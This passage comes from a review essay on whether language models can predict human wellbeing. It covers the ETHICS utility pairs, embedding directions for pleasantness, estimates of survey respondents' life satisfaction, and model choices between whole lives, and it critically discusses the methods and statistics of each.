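Word averaging averages the meanings of a scenario's words and ignores their order. It gets about two thirds of the ordinary pairs right, so many of them must be solvable by noticing which scenario has the nicer words. To build the hard test, Hendrycks and colleagues trained two small language models on part of the data, tested them on the rest, and repeated this until every example had a score. They then picked the examples on which these models did worst. A model can score below 50% on the hard test because the pairs were chosen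 to make similar models fail.

GPT-3 was by far the largest model in the comparison and the only one not trained on the pairs. Its prompt gave five activities with made-up ratings from 1 to 10 (7 for a walk in the park, 5 for a walk in a parking lot), and it then rated each scenario separately. On the hard test it came within three points of the best trained model.

Some of RoBERTa-large's utilities were absurd. It gave 15.2 to winning $100,000, 14.9 to winning $101,000 and 11.5 to winning $101,101. It gave 0.2 to a cup that is half full and −1.7 to one that is half empty, and it rated the death of everyone on Earth as more pleasant than a severe car accident. The mistake about money may have come from telling workers to avoid pairs that differ only in an amount, which would have given the model little chance to learn that more money is better.

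### A direction for pleasantness

Freire, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *Uncovering Latent Human Wellbeing in Language Model Embeddings*, tested whether models pick up this kind of knowledge before anyone trains them on the task. They used embeddings, lists of numbers with which a model represents a text. OpenAI's text-embedding-ada-002, for example, turns any text into 1,536 numbers, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The method has five steps:

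1. Compute the embedding of every scenario in the training set.
2. Rescale each of the 1,536 numbers so that it has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 across scenarios.
3. Find the direction in which the embeddings differ most from one another. This is the first principal component, and finding it doesn't require the workers' rankings.
4. Give each scenario a score for how far along that direction it lies.
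5. Subtract one scenario's score from the other's in each pair, and use the rankings to learn which end of the direction is the pleasant one and where to put the cut-off.

This single direction ranked 73.9% of the ordinary test pairs correctly. BERT-large reached 74.6% after training on all the training pairs. With the 300 most important directions instead of one, the best result was 81.8%, about the same as ALBERT's.

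The 73.9% overstates typical performance a little. Freire and colleagues tried 14 models and five ways of phrasing the input, and this was a particularly good combination. They also point out that the choice of data helps. The workers wrote these scenarios to differ in pleasantness, so it is less surprising that they vary most in pleasantness. In a random collection of texts, the largest differences would probably be in topic or style.

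Larger models did better, but the trend was weak. With 300 directions, accuracy never fell with model size in any of the four families tested. With one direction, larger models in Microsoft's DeBERTa family sometimes did worse than smaller ones, and the pattern depended on how the researchers phrased the input. *Uncovering Latent Human Wellbeing in LLM Embeddings* (Freire, Tan and Emmons, 2023) reported that looking for directions in the differences between paired scenarios raised the best accuracy from 68.4% to 73.7%, but in the 2024 version this advantage was small, and the best-known result came from scenarios embedded separately.

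Researchers have since found similar directions in newer models. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, had Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 write stories about characters feeling each of 171 emotions, and averaged the model's internal activity over the stories for each emotion. The first principal component ran from fear and panic to joy and optimism. It correlated at 0.81 with people's pleasantness ratings for the 45 emotions covered by an earlier study. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (2026) reports peak correlations between 0.72 and 0.83 in two open models. *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (2026) describes the same ordering in a model that had not been trained to act as an assistant, so learning to predict text seems to be enough to produce it. Sofroniew and colleagues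 don't find this very surprising, and expect a simple embedding model to show something similar.

Models also use these directions. In *Nine Emotion Centroids*, Radwan (2026) used about 450 short passages to find one and deleted it from the internal activity of Qwen3-8B, an open model. The model's accuracy at telling positive sentences from negative ones fell from 87.6% to 50.5%, no better than guessing.

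But a sentence can sound positive even when things are going badly for the person in it. Sofroniew and colleagues tested this with a message from somebody who feels great, has just taken Tylenol for pain and wants more. When they raised the dose from 1,000 to a life-threatening 8,000 milligrams and kept the message just as cheerful, activity associated with the word "terrified" increased in the later stages of the model's processing. So that model's representations respond to what is happening as well as to tone.

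### Scores of newer models

GPT-4 chose the preferred scenario in 88% of 100 hard-test pairs in *An Evaluation of GPT-4 on the ETHICS Dataset* (Rodionov, Goertzel and Goertzel, 2023). With so few pairs, the true figure could be from about 80% to 93%, but even 80% is well above ALBERT's 67.4%. However, GPT-4 had an easier task because it was given both scenarios together and picked the one a normal American would prefer, without assigning a utility to either. The dataset may also have been in its training data.

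On *JETHICS* (Takeshita and Rzepka, 2025), a Japanese dataset built in the same way, GPT-4o got 93.4% of the wellbeing pairs right, and the smaller GPT-4o mini got 59.7%.

*Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models* (Huang, Kwak and An, 2026) reports the only 2026 result for the English task, 72.7% for GPT-5 on a sample of 100 items. The test wasn't fair, so the lower score doesn't show that models have got worse. The same answer was correct for every item, so a model that always gave it would have scored 100%. The prompt also asked for a moral judgment in four steps instead of asking which scenario was more pleasant. Given GPT-4o's performance, the best current models would probably get nearly all of the pairs right. Researchers still use the pairs for other purposes, such as finding the parts of a model involved in utilitarian judgments, as in *Where Paths Split*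 (2026).

### What a high score proves

A high score shows that a model can predict the judgments outsiders agree on when they read a short text. The workers who ranked the first-date scenarios imagined a typical person's reaction, and nobody checked their rankings against reports from people who had been on such a date.

That probably matters little for scenarios like these, because people are good at predicting whether something will feel better or worse. It matters more for long-term effects, where the forecasters in the German panel ranked widowhood and unemployment in the wrong order. If workers made the same mistake, a model that ranked the two correctly would be marked wrong.

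The pairs also rarely require comparisons between different kinds of good. Workers had to word the two scenarios similarly, so most pairs vary one detail of a single situation. A model could rank all such pairs correctly and still be unable to help the woman with the job offer, who has to weigh a salary against her friends.

Throwing out disputed sets makes the labels cleaner and the test easier. In the Japanese dataset, agreement among the workers who checked the wellbeing pairs was only 0.18, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The other categories ranged from 0.59 to 0.78. Takeshita and Rzepka say this is because wellbeing is subjective. They dropped the examples on which workers were split, so GPT-4o's 93.4% covers only the remaining pairs. An adviser can't skip the disputed cases, because people mostly ask for advice when the answer isn't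 obvious.

Early models were poor at identifying when people would disagree, an ability that would be useful in an adviser. Hendrycks and colleagues tested this on moral dilemmas from Reddit. Given a contentious story and a clear-cut one, the models were less certain about the contentious story between 56% and 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

Even perfect rankings would not be enough for a system to weigh one person's gain against another's loss, because utilities, like happiness scales, can be stretched without changing the order. Suppose a plan moves one person from a utility of 1 to 3 and another from 6 to 5, so the total rises by 1. Squaring all the utilities leaves the model's test score the same, but the gain is now 8 and the loss 11, so the total falls by 3.

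Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge part of this problem when they note that utilities are defined only up to a positive affine transformation, so the zero point and the size of the unit are arbitrary. But that result, from von Neumann and Morgenstern, applies to utilities derived from choices between gambles. Rankings of guaranteed outcomes determine even less, because they also leave open the relative sizes of the gaps between outcomes.

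The training loss does produce gaps of definite sizes, but they reflect how predictable the ranking is. If a share $p$ of workers prefer $s_1$, the loss is smallest when

$$U(s_1) - U(s_2) = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

The ideal gap in utility between two scenarios depends on how many people prefer one to the other, so it doesn't measure how much better that one is. If 99% of people prefer a toothbrush with soft bristles to one that hurts their gums, the ideal gap is 4.6. If 60% would rather have a close family than a brilliant career, the ideal gap is only 0.4, although far more is at stake. RoBERTa's utilities don't measure amounts of wellbeing either. It scored saving a million lives only 0.5 higher than saving a thousand, but scored describing the cup as half full 1.9 higher than describing it as half empty.

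### Interpreting imprecise commands

Hendrycks and colleagues also argue, more modestly, that knowing how much people generally like different states of the world could help a system interpret imprecise commands. Somebody who asks an assistant for the cheapest flight to Rome probably doesn't want to spend the night on an airport floor to save four dollars, but hasn't said so because any person would know.

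This is a good argument, and the dataset suits it well. When a user leaves something out of her request, an assistant needs to know what people typically prefer, and it can ask her when people's preferences differ. It only has to rank a few interpretations of the request, so it doesn't need a unit for comparing wellbeing between people.

Commenters on the LessWrong post of *Uncovering Latent Human Wellbeing in LLM Embeddings* thought that even this made too much of the results. They objected that the dataset reflects a very simple form of hedonism and leaves out most of what people value. One added that an advanced AI system would certainly know what people want, and that the hard part is getting it to care. The objection about hedonism is fair, but knowing what people want still matters for building a system that cares about it.

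In reply, one of the researchers asked whether a model's knowledge of wellbeing is robust enough to serve as an optimisation target. RoBERTa's clearly wasn't, since a system built to maximise its utilities would turn down an extra 1,101 dollars in prize money. Such errors would matter less in an assistant that only used the utilities to interpret requests, because the user could correct an occasional misreading.

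## Predicting the life satisfaction of survey respondents worldwide

The workers who ranked everyday scenarios were guessing how a typical person would feel. Surveys offer a better check because respondents rate their own lives. A researcher can give a model what a respondent said about her circumstances, have it estimate her life satisfaction without seeing her rating, and compare the estimate with that rating.

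In *Simulating human well-being with large language models*, Pataranutaporn, Powdthavee and colleagues (2025) used language models to predict the life satisfaction of 64,000 people in the World Values Survey, which asks the same questions across the world. They drew 1,000 respondents at random from each of 64 countries and turned up to 46 of each person's answers into a short profile. One describes a woman in Brazil, aged 25 to 34, who finished secondary school, works full time, is in good health and rates her freedom over her own life at 7 out of 10. Profiles also covered things like income, marriage, religion, trust in the police and whether the family had gone without food. The prompt then asked "Overall, how satisfied is this person with their life nowadays?" and requested a number from 0 to 10.

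Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, Google's Gemma 3 and Meta's Llama 3.3 estimated respondents' life satisfaction. For comparison, the researchers fitted two linear regressions, which predict life satisfaction from a weighted sum of a respondent's characteristics. They fitted the regressions to 80% of the respondents and tested all six methods on the other 20%.

### How large the errors were

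The regressions missed people's answers by 1.37 points on average. GPT-4o mini and Llama each missed by 1.57 points, Gemma by 1.80, and Claude by between 1.57 and 1.80.

The comparison favored the regressions, which had learned from the life satisfaction of about 51,000 people in the same survey. The language models were given no one's ratings and had to rely on what they had learned from text. The gap of 0.20 to 0.43 points is therefore roughly how much accuracy is lost by using general knowledge instead of survey data. The study didn't test how well a language model would do after training on the same answers.

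Pataranutaporn and colleagues compare the gap of 0.43 points to the effect of losing a job or getting married. This comparison overstates the gap, which is an average loss of accuracy, not a shift in somebody's score. Even the regressions were off by three times the gap, because the profiles leave out much of what makes people satisfied with their lives.

Guessing the average for everybody is a more useful comparison. *Large Language Models Predict Human Well-being* (2025), an earlier version of the paper, gives the respondents' average as 7.0 and the standard deviation as 2.28. If the answers followed a bell curve, guessing 7 every time would be off by about 1.8 points on average. The two best models improved on that rough baseline by a little over half as much as the regressions did, and Gemma barely improved on it.

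Gemma's main error was that its estimates were generally too low. They averaged 6.0, while the other three models' averages were between 6.9 and 7.3. The prompt may have caused part of this error, because its scale started at 0 and the survey's starts at 1. A 6 on the prompt's scale is equivalent to a 6.4 on the survey's. An error in the general level is also easy to correct by adding a constant, and it doesn't matter when a system compares two options for the same person.

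All the methods were least accurate for people who rated their lives at 4 or below and most accurate for those who answered between 6 and 8, and this pattern was stronger for the language models than for the regressions. This is troubling because a welfare-based system would most need to identify the people who are doing badly.

### Why estimates should vary less than answers

The four models made errors at the ends of the scale, and their estimates also varied less than people's answers. The standard deviations of their estimates ranged from 1.36 (Claude) down to 1.07 (Llama), which is 41% to 53% lower than for people's answers.

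In *Large Language Models Substantially Compress Well-Being Dispersion*, Powdthavee (2026) repeated the exercise in September 2026 with six newer models and 93,901 respondents from 66 countries and territories. The profiles were similar but left out respondents' ratings of their own health. Among people at the same income level, the models' estimates were again less spread out than the respondents' answers, by between 24% and 60%.

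Some compression of the predicted range is appropriate when information is limited. Suppose two people with one profile answer 5 and 9, and two people with another profile answer 3 and 7. A model can't distinguish between people with the same profile, so its best guess is their average, which is 7 for the first pair and 5 for the second. The guesses then run only from 5 to 7, while the answers run from 3 to 9. The model could match the full range by guessing 9 for the first pair and 3 for the second, but its average squared error would rise from 4 to 8, which is worse than the 5 it would get by guessing 6 for everyone.

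The general rule follows from the same idea. Let $G$ be the average answer among everyone with a given profile, which is the guess with the smallest average squared error. A person's answer is then $Y = G + e$, where $e$ is whatever the profile can't explain. Since $e$ averages zero for every profile, it is uncorrelated with $G$, and so the covariance of $G$ and $Y$ is just the variance of $G$. The correlation between guesses and answers is therefore

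$$r = \frac{\text{Var}(G)}{\text{SD}(G)\,\text{SD}(Y)} = \frac{\text{SD}(G)}{\text{SD}(Y)}$$

which rearranges to

$$\text{SD(best guess)} = r \times \text{SD(answers)}$$

The four people's answers have a standard deviation of 2.24, and the correlation $r$ between guesses and answers is 0.45, so the guesses should have a standard deviation of about 0.45 × 2.24 = 1, as they do. Unless the profile fully determines the answer, $r$ is below 1 and the best guesses vary less than the answers.

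In *Validating LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Samples*, D'Ecclesiis, Castellacci and Ahmadi (2026) report figures that illustrate the rule, although their survey was about attitudes to AI. They gave four language models the profiles of European respondents and also trained conventional statistical models on the respondents' answers. The table shows their results for general attitudes, on a scale from 1 to 4. "Relative spread" is the standard deviation of the estimates divided by that of the answers, and "typical error" is the square root of the average squared error. The calibration slope $b$, calculated here from the first two columns, should be close to 1.

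| Method | Correlation $r$ | Relative spread | Slope $b$ | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest (trained on answers) | 0.52 | 0.48 | 1.09 | 0.50 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.40 | 0.54 | 0.75 | 0.54 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.39 | 0.78 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.38 | 0.85 | 0.44 | 0.60 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.37 | 1.33 | 0.28 | 0.79 |

For the trained model, the first two numbers nearly match, as the rule requires. The four language models have similar correlations, but those whose estimates vary more have larger errors. Grok's estimates vary more than people's answers do and have by far the largest errors. Even Claude's estimates, which vary the least of the four, should have varied less. The figures imply that guessing the average for everybody would give a typical error of about 0.58. GPT and Grok did worse than this, and Gemini did no better.

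Most of the compression in the language models' 2025 estimates of life satisfaction appears to have been appropriate. Pataranutaporn and colleagues don't report correlations, but the regressions' average error of 1.37 allows a rough estimate. If the errors followed a bell curve, their standard deviation would be about 1.72. That would leave 57% of the variance in answers unexplained, which implies a correlation of about 0.66. Best guesses from these profiles would then have a standard deviation of about 0.66 × 2.28, or 1.5. The language models' estimates had standard deviations of 1.07 to 1.36, which aren't far below this. The ideal spread for the models was smaller still, because they predicted less accurately than the regressions.

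The same arithmetic suggests that Gemini 3.8 Flash, the least compressed of the newer models, may have spread its estimates too widely. They varied 76% as much as the answers of people at the same income level, which would be right only if the estimates and answers correlated at 0.76. That is higher than the correlation the regressions seem to have reached after being fitted to tens of thousands of answers. GPT-5.6 Luna's estimates varied 40% as much as the answers, which would require a correlation of only 0.40. Powdthavee doesn't report the correlations, so it is unclear which of the six models compressed their estimates by the right amount. Comparisons between the models are also uncertain because each gave only one estimate per person at its provider's default settings, and some of the spread may be random.

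The instructions also encouraged compression, because the models had to answer as the person "would most likely answer", in a single whole number. If 30% of people with some profile answer 8 and the rest are scattered between 1 and 7, the most likely answer for everyone with that profile is 8.

A model's estimates can vary less than people's answers and still vary more than the available information justifies. In *Answering the persona, not the person*, Suchecki and Florès (2026) had two models use the profiles of 14,000 people from 28 countries in the European Social Survey to estimate their answers to 15 questions, including one on life satisfaction. Both models got the average level of life satisfaction almost exactly right. In a subsample of 1,000 people, GPT-5-mini's estimates varied about 69% as much as people's own answers. But in a regression, the profiles explained at most 27% of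 the variance in answers to any of the 15 questions, so the best guesses from the profiles would vary only about half as much as the answers, which means GPT-5-mini relied too heavily on the profiles.

### The weights on different circumstances

A model's estimates can vary as much as people's real answers but depend on the wrong characteristics. Pataranutaporn and colleagues checked for this by running the same regression five times, once on people's own answers and once on each of the four models' estimates. Each regression measures how much ratings differ with one characteristic, such as employment, among people who are the same in everything else recorded.

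All four models correctly estimated lower satisfaction for people who were unemployed or in poor health, but they overestimated the difference. They also gave too much weight to education and to believing that democracy is important, though in the earlier version of the paper, Pataranutaporn and colleagues say the finding on education does not apply to Claude. The models gave too little weight to income and to how free people felt to shape their own lives. People who felt freer were much more satisfied in the survey. Satisfaction in the survey also rises steeply from the second step of the ten-step income scale to the top, but the models' estimates rose much less.

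Powdthavee's newer models seem at first to have corrected the error about income. The table's second column shows the rise in life satisfaction for each step up the income ladder, and the third shows the average standard deviation of life satisfaction among people on the same step.

| Source | Rise per income step | Spread within steps | Compression |
|---|---|---|---|
| People's own answers | 0.217 | 2.17 | |
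| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.240 | 1.64 | 24% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.239 | 1.02 | 53% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0.249 | 0.98 | 55% |
| Qwen 3.7 Plus | 0.284 | 0.95 | 56% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.262 | 0.90 | 59% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.256 | 0.86 | 60% |

All six slopes are slightly too steep, whereas the 2025 models' slopes were too flat. But the earlier study compared people who differed in income and were otherwise alike, while the later one compared everybody on one income step with everybody on the next. Richer people also tend to be better educated and less likely to be out of work. A model that gives too little weight to income itself, and too much to education and employment, could still get the overall difference between rich and poor about right.

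To separate the effect of income from that of the rest of the profile, Powdthavee had Claude Sonnet 5 estimate the life satisfaction of 2,000 respondents at each of the ten income steps, with everything else in their profiles unchanged. The estimate rose by 0.154 points per step. That is about three fifths of the 0.262 in the table, so much of the difference between the model's estimates for rich and poor respondents comes from other details in their profiles. Powdthavee gives no matching figure for real people who differ only in income, so we can't tell whether 0.154 is still too low.

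GPT-5-mini based its estimates of life satisfaction largely on two lines of the profile. Suchecki and Florès found that how people felt about their household income accounted for 36% of the variation in the estimates that the profiles explained, and how they rated their health accounted for 31%. Whether someone was working, retired or studying came third, at 8%. When the researchers removed these three lines, the variance of the estimates fell by about four fifths, and the model gave much the same estimate for almost everyone.

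### Do the errors look human?

To correct these errors, it helps to know whether they resemble the errors of people imagining a situation or have another source. The World Values Survey allows only an indirect version of the forecaster-or-experiencer test, because it has reports from people living in each situation but no forecasts from people imagining it. The direction of the models' errors is still informative.

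The exaggerated penalties for unemployment and illness look like the focusing illusion, which also leads outsiders to overestimate how miserable dialysis patients and paraplegics are. Failing to account for adaptation could add to the error about illness, since many respondents in poor health will have been ill for years. This failure explains less of the error about unemployment, because people in the German panel who stayed out of work didn't seem to get used to it.

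Income and freedom don't fit this explanation. The profiles list both as plainly as unemployment, so a model with a general focusing illusion should exaggerate their effects too, but the 2025 models understated them.

Pataranutaporn and colleagues argue that the models' estimates reflect how people write. People publicly discuss education as a mark of success, and Western writers in particular dwell on the misery of losing a job. People write less about feeling free to run their own lives, although this feeling is associated with a larger difference in satisfaction. This explanation would account for both overestimates and underestimates, but it is hard to test because almost any pattern of errors could be attributed to what people write about.

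Some of the errors may also come from how the model divides effects between related factors. Losing a job lowers life satisfaction partly through lost income. The regression on people's answers attributes that part to income, but a language model that has learned how unhappy unemployed people are may attribute it to unemployment. It would then overstate the effect of unemployment and understate that of income, without being badly wrong about an unemployed person's overall satisfaction. The same could happen with education, which adds little to satisfaction once researchers hold income, health and marriage constant.

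Researchers could settle much of this by giving the same profiles to human raters. If the raters also exaggerated the importance of unemployment and overlooked freedom, the models probably learned a common human mistake, but if the raters weighted both correctly, the error would be specific to the models. Neither of the two World Values Survey studies included human raters.

### Weights are not effects

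Even a model that matched the weight of every factor in the survey might not correctly predict how a change in someone's circumstances would affect their life satisfaction. The survey interviewed each person once, so its data show only how life satisfaction differs between people in different situations.

Freedom is the clearest case. The same person rates her freedom and her satisfaction in the same interview, so a good mood or a habit of choosing high numbers raises both ratings. This probably explains some of the large weight on freedom. A model that gives freedom less weight will predict survey answers less well, but it could estimate more accurately how much a person would gain from more control over her life.

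Income has a similar problem, because respondents place themselves on the income ladder, and contented people may place themselves higher. Powdthavee found that many Iraqi respondents had nearly identical numbers for income and life satisfaction, and left Iraq out of the main comparison between countries.

If the woman with the job offer moved up two steps on the income ladder, Claude Sonnet 5's estimate of her life satisfaction would rise by about 0.3 points. That figure is an estimated difference between two otherwise similar people with different incomes, but she wants to know how a higher salary would change her own life. The profiles are even less help in estimating the effect of what she would give up, because they include how important friends are to a respondent but not whether the respondent has any nearby.

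### Flattened countries

People in similar circumstances report very different life satisfaction depending on which country they live in. After adjusting for personal characteristics, Pataranutaporn and colleagues found that country averages ranged from 2.1 points below the United States to 1.0 point above it. Mexico, Colombia and Peru were near the top, and Ethiopia, Iraq and Zimbabwe were at the bottom.

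The language models' estimates mostly stayed within half a point of the American level, and Llama's within 0.2. The models rated the three Latin American countries no higher than the United States, and sometimes lower. Every profile named the country, so the estimates varied too little between countries because the models made too little use of that information, not because they lacked it.

More recent models also seem to give too little weight to country. Suchecki and Florès found that country accounted for 32% of what the profiles could predict about people's answers, averaged over 15 questions. The share was 14% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 9% for GPT-5-mini. Most of the questions were about politics and values, so the figures for life satisfaction alone could be different.

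Whether the models are wrong about wellbeing itself is less clear. Mexicans may be more satisfied than their circumstances suggest, or they may be more inclined to choose high numbers. Pataranutaporn and colleagues reply that the differences persist across repeated surveys and earlier studies. That rules out random noise, but a national habit of choosing high numbers would persist too. So by flattening these differences, the models certainly mispredict people's answers, and probably also misjudge, to some unknown extent, how their lives are going.

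Errors for individuals were larger in countries with lower incomes, more inequality or less internet use. The researchers attribute this to the training text, which comes mostly from rich, well-connected places. This is plausible, but life satisfaction in poorer countries may also be harder to predict with any method. Powdthavee cites research showing that differences in wellbeing within countries shrink as economies grow. Where answers vary more, errors tend to be larger even when a predictor has equally good information about every country.

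The models' estimates of how satisfaction varies with income are better evidence that they have learned too much from rich countries. In the survey, satisfaction rises more steeply with income in less developed countries than in more developed ones, but the four models gave nearly the same slope for both, too shallow for the first group and too steep for the second. Iraq's odd data may make the survey's slope for less developed countries slightly too steep, but a single country can't account for much of the contrast. If the survey's slopes even roughly reflect the effect of income on satisfaction, a system relying on the models' estimates would undervalue extra money for people in less developed countries, where it would help most.

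### Correcting a model with findings

Claude 3.5 Haiku rated people in Ethiopia, Kenya, Nigeria and Zimbabwe as about as satisfied with their lives as similar Americans, or more satisfied, although they report much lower satisfaction. To see whether telling the model about this error would correct it, Pataranutaporn and colleagues added one sentence to its prompt, saying that sub-Saharan African countries tend to report lower average life satisfaction than many other regions. They compared its estimates for 14 countries with and without the sentence.

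Estimates for all four African countries fell below the American level. Their errors shrank substantially, but a gap remained. Estimates changed for Latin America and for countries such as Japan and Germany, which the sentence didn't mention. The sentence also changed how much weight the model gave to personal characteristics.

Adding a finding to the prompt can therefore help, but the model also applies it to cases where it doesn't apply. The method also requires existing survey data, so nobody would know which finding to add for a country without wellbeing data, where a cheap estimate would be most valuable.

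Another experiment used invented facts to test how models generalize from new information. The researchers had an AI system write fake research papers claiming, for example, that listening to unicorn voices raises life satisfaction and that having a dinosaur companion lowers it. They put these papers in the models' prompts and added a clause to each profile saying that the person listened to unicorns, had a dinosaur companion, or fit one of five other statements. The papers never mentioned these five, which formed a gradual progression from the unicorn statement to the dinosaur one. One of them, listed in the earlier version, was keeping an ancient dragon as a pet.

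For GPT, Gemma and Llama, the estimates changed smoothly along the path. Swapping the claims in the papers reversed the slope, and fake papers on unrelated subjects produced no slope. Claude's estimates moved the same way, but too little to distinguish them from those of a model given no papers.

The experiment doesn't establish Pataranutaporn and colleagues' conclusion that the models go by similarity of wording and don't understand the concepts. Someone who believed that dinosaur companions make people miserable might reasonably expect a pet dragon to do the same, because the cases are similar. It would therefore be odd to see the flat line between the two ends that the researchers treat as the correct result.

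The result is still worrying because three of the four models adopted invented findings and extended them to cases that the papers never covered. If a model's training text contains a false belief about what makes people happy, that belief could affect its estimates for related cases in the same way. This kind of spread may also explain why the sentence about Africa changed estimates elsewhere.

### Where satisfaction varies most

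Average life satisfaction does not show how much people's answers vary, and they vary most among the poor. On the lowest of the ten income steps, the standard deviation of people's answers is about 45% above the average for all steps. It falls to 15% below average on the seventh step, then returns to about average at the top.

Powdthavee tested whether compression erases this pattern by dividing each model's standard deviation on each step by the model's own average. For example, if people's answers had standard deviations of 3 on one step and 2 on another, and a model's estimates had 1.5 and 1, the model would have halved both but kept their relative sizes.

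The models' estimates largely reproduced the human pattern, though none matched it exactly. All six models showed the most variation on the lowest income step, less as income rose, and an increase on the highest step. Claude Sonnet 5's estimates varied 58% more than their average on the lowest step, 17% less on the seventh and 22% more on the tenth. The overall decline in variation was nearly the same for Claude Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek as for people, and steeper for the other four models. As in the human data, the models' estimates also varied more among unemployed people than among those with jobs, and more among people who feel little control over their lives than among those who feel a lot.

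A model can reproduce this pattern without any special understanding of inequality if it makes sensible guesses about individuals. In the experiment that changed only people's income, variation did not decline steadily as income rose. When Powdthavee instead removed income from the profiles, the decline stayed almost exactly the same for Claude and became only somewhat weaker for Gemini and DeepSeek. The pattern must therefore come from the rest of the profile. This is probably because poor people's circumstances differ more from one another, since some go without food or medicine and others don't. Linear regressions also reproduced much of the pattern.

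### When compression does harm

The models broadly identified the income groups in which very low satisfaction is most common, but often misjudged how common it is. Miscounting can occur even when compression is entirely correct. In the example with two profiles, one person in four answers 3 but no best guess is below 5, so a system that counted the people estimated at 3 or below would find none. Estimating how many people are doing very badly requires the range of likely answers for each profile as well as the best guess.

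Compression beyond what the rule allows also makes real differences look too small, as it did for the five invented people. A model that shrank every difference by the same proportion would still keep its own comparisons in the right order, but the 2025 models shrank some differences and stretched others. Suppose a charity can either give cash to ten people, raising each one's satisfaction by 0.4 points, or find jobs for five people, raising each one's by 0.6. The cash does more good, with a total gain of 4 points against 3. A model that halved both effects would still rank the cash first, by 2 points to 1.5. A model that halved the effect of income and overstated that of employment by half would put the cash at 2 points and the jobs at 4.5, so a charity relying on it would fund the wrong programme.

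## Choosing between whole lives

A charity choosing between giving cash and finding people jobs needs to know how people weigh money against other goods. Economists usually infer this from people's choices. The strongest evidence so far that language models can estimate these weights comes from *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs* (Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues, 2026), which had Americans and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 choose between the same pairs of completed lives.

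### The stories

A research assistant wrote 28 life stories, 14 about women and 14 about men. Each story describes a person's work, income, family, friends, hobbies and death in three to five paragraphs. A sample story, which wasn't part of the survey, is about Mia, who grows up poor in Tennessee, makes a living playing folk music with her brothers, collects cowboy boots, never marries and dies of meningitis.

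A computer varied five details of each story at random:

- the age at death, from 60 to 90
- the household income, from a third below to a third above a typical figure for the person's job
- the year of death, from 2000 to 2019, which together with the age fixed the year of birth
- whether the story mentioned some hardship at work, such as Mia's arguments with her siblings about the band
- whether it mentioned that the person had been in good health before the final illness

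The age at death in each story is randomly set to 65 or 85, so researchers can separate the effect of a longer life from the effect of everything else.

In March and April 2025, the researchers recruited Americans through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Each participant read six pairs of stories and, for each pair, answered "Which life would you prefer for yourself?" After the researchers removed people who had rushed or failed checks for AI use, 3,050 remained. Of these, 2,162 also completed a second round, which included one pair they had already seen. The two rounds produced 31,272 choices, and the researchers analyzed the 29,748 that they could weight to match the adult population.

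GPT-5.4, then OpenAI's most capable model, was given the same pairs and told to answer as an adult American. It answered each pair twice, once directly with a single letter and once after it was allowed to reason.

GPT-5.4 couldn't have learned the human results from its training text, because nobody had published them when it made its choices. *Living Large or Long* (Chandra, 2025), the survey's public registration, describes the design but contains no data. The research assistant had written the stories by early November 2022, before chatbots were in wide use, so their picture of a good life didn't come from a language model. The training text almost certainly includes older estimates of what people would pay to live longer, which mostly come from the extra wages in dangerous jobs. Those estimates may have helped GPT-5.4 approximate the human answer for longevity.

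### Better than asking a stranger

Two people who saw the same pair of lives chose the same one 61% of the time. GPT-5.4 agreed with a given person 66% of the time when it answered directly, and 68% when it reasoned first. The model's choice therefore predicted a person's choice better than another person's choice did.

This is less surprising than it sounds. Suppose 80% of people prefer life A to life B. Two people picked at random will agree 68% of the time, because both prefer A in 64% of cases and both prefer B in 4%. Someone who always predicts A will be right 80% of the time without knowing anything about the individuals.

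People are also inconsistent. When participants saw the same pair again about four weeks later, they made the same choice only 74% of the time. GPT-5.4 repeated its choice 92% of the time when answering directly and 94% when reasoning.

### Separating noise, taste and accuracy

The model and a person can disagree because either answer contains random error, because the person has unusual tastes, or because the model mispredicts what most people prefer. Abdel Haq and colleagues estimated how much each cause contributes using correlations, which in this study equal the share of agreements minus the share of disagreements. The correlation is 0.489 for one person asked twice, 0.217 for two different people, 0.832 for GPT-5.4 asked twice without reasoning, and 0.326 for GPT-5.4 and a person.

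They began with noise. Suppose that people answer at random with probability $\nu$ and otherwise follow their real preference. Two answers from the same person are correlated only if both are genuine, so

$$(1-\nu)^2 = 0.489$$

which makes $\nu$ about 0.30. People behaved as if they had tossed a coin for 30% of their choices. The same calculation gives 9% for GPT-5.4.

The next step measures differences in taste. If everyone had the same preferences, two people would agree as often as one person asked twice, but they agree much less. Let $q$ be the share of people who really prefer the first life in a pair. The genuine preferences of two people then have a correlation of $(2q-1)^2$, and

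$$0.217 = 0.489 \times \text{average of }(2q-1)^2$$

The average is therefore about 0.44. With an assumption about how $q$ varies from pair to pair, the researchers estimate that 80% of people prefer the more popular life in an average pair.

This makes it possible to work out how a model that always knew the majority preference would perform. It would match a person's real preference 80% of the time and miss it 20% of the time, a correlation of about 0.59. Noise in the person's answers and in the model's own reduces this:

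$$0.699 \times 0.912 \times 0.592 \approx 0.378$$

GPT-5.4's actual correlation with people was 0.326. Dividing this by 0.378 gives 0.86, so the model identified the majority preference in an estimated 86% of pairs, or 92% with reasoning. The calculation assumes that the model picks a side at random in the remaining pairs, so it would also be right in half of those.

The estimate has a standard error of about 12 percentage points, so the true figure for direct answers could be as low as 63% or as high as 100%. It also depends mostly on pairs with a clear favourite, because choosing the less popular life barely lowers the correlation when people split 52 to 48. The model probably makes most of its mistakes on close pairs, and if so, it picks the more popular life less often than estimated.

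GPT-5.4 still had little room to improve. It matched individual choices 66% to 68% of the time, and people's answers are so noisy that even a model that always picked the majority answer would match only 71%.

### What a year of life is worth

Predicting which of two lives people prefer requires only a ranking. To find out how much they would give up for a longer life, the researchers ran a regression of the choices on the differences between the two lives:

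$$P(\text{choose A}) = \text{story effects} + \beta_I\,\Delta\ln(\text{income}) + \beta_L\,\Delta\ln(\text{age at death}) + \dots$$

The value of a longer life in terms of income is the ratio $\beta_L/\beta_I$.

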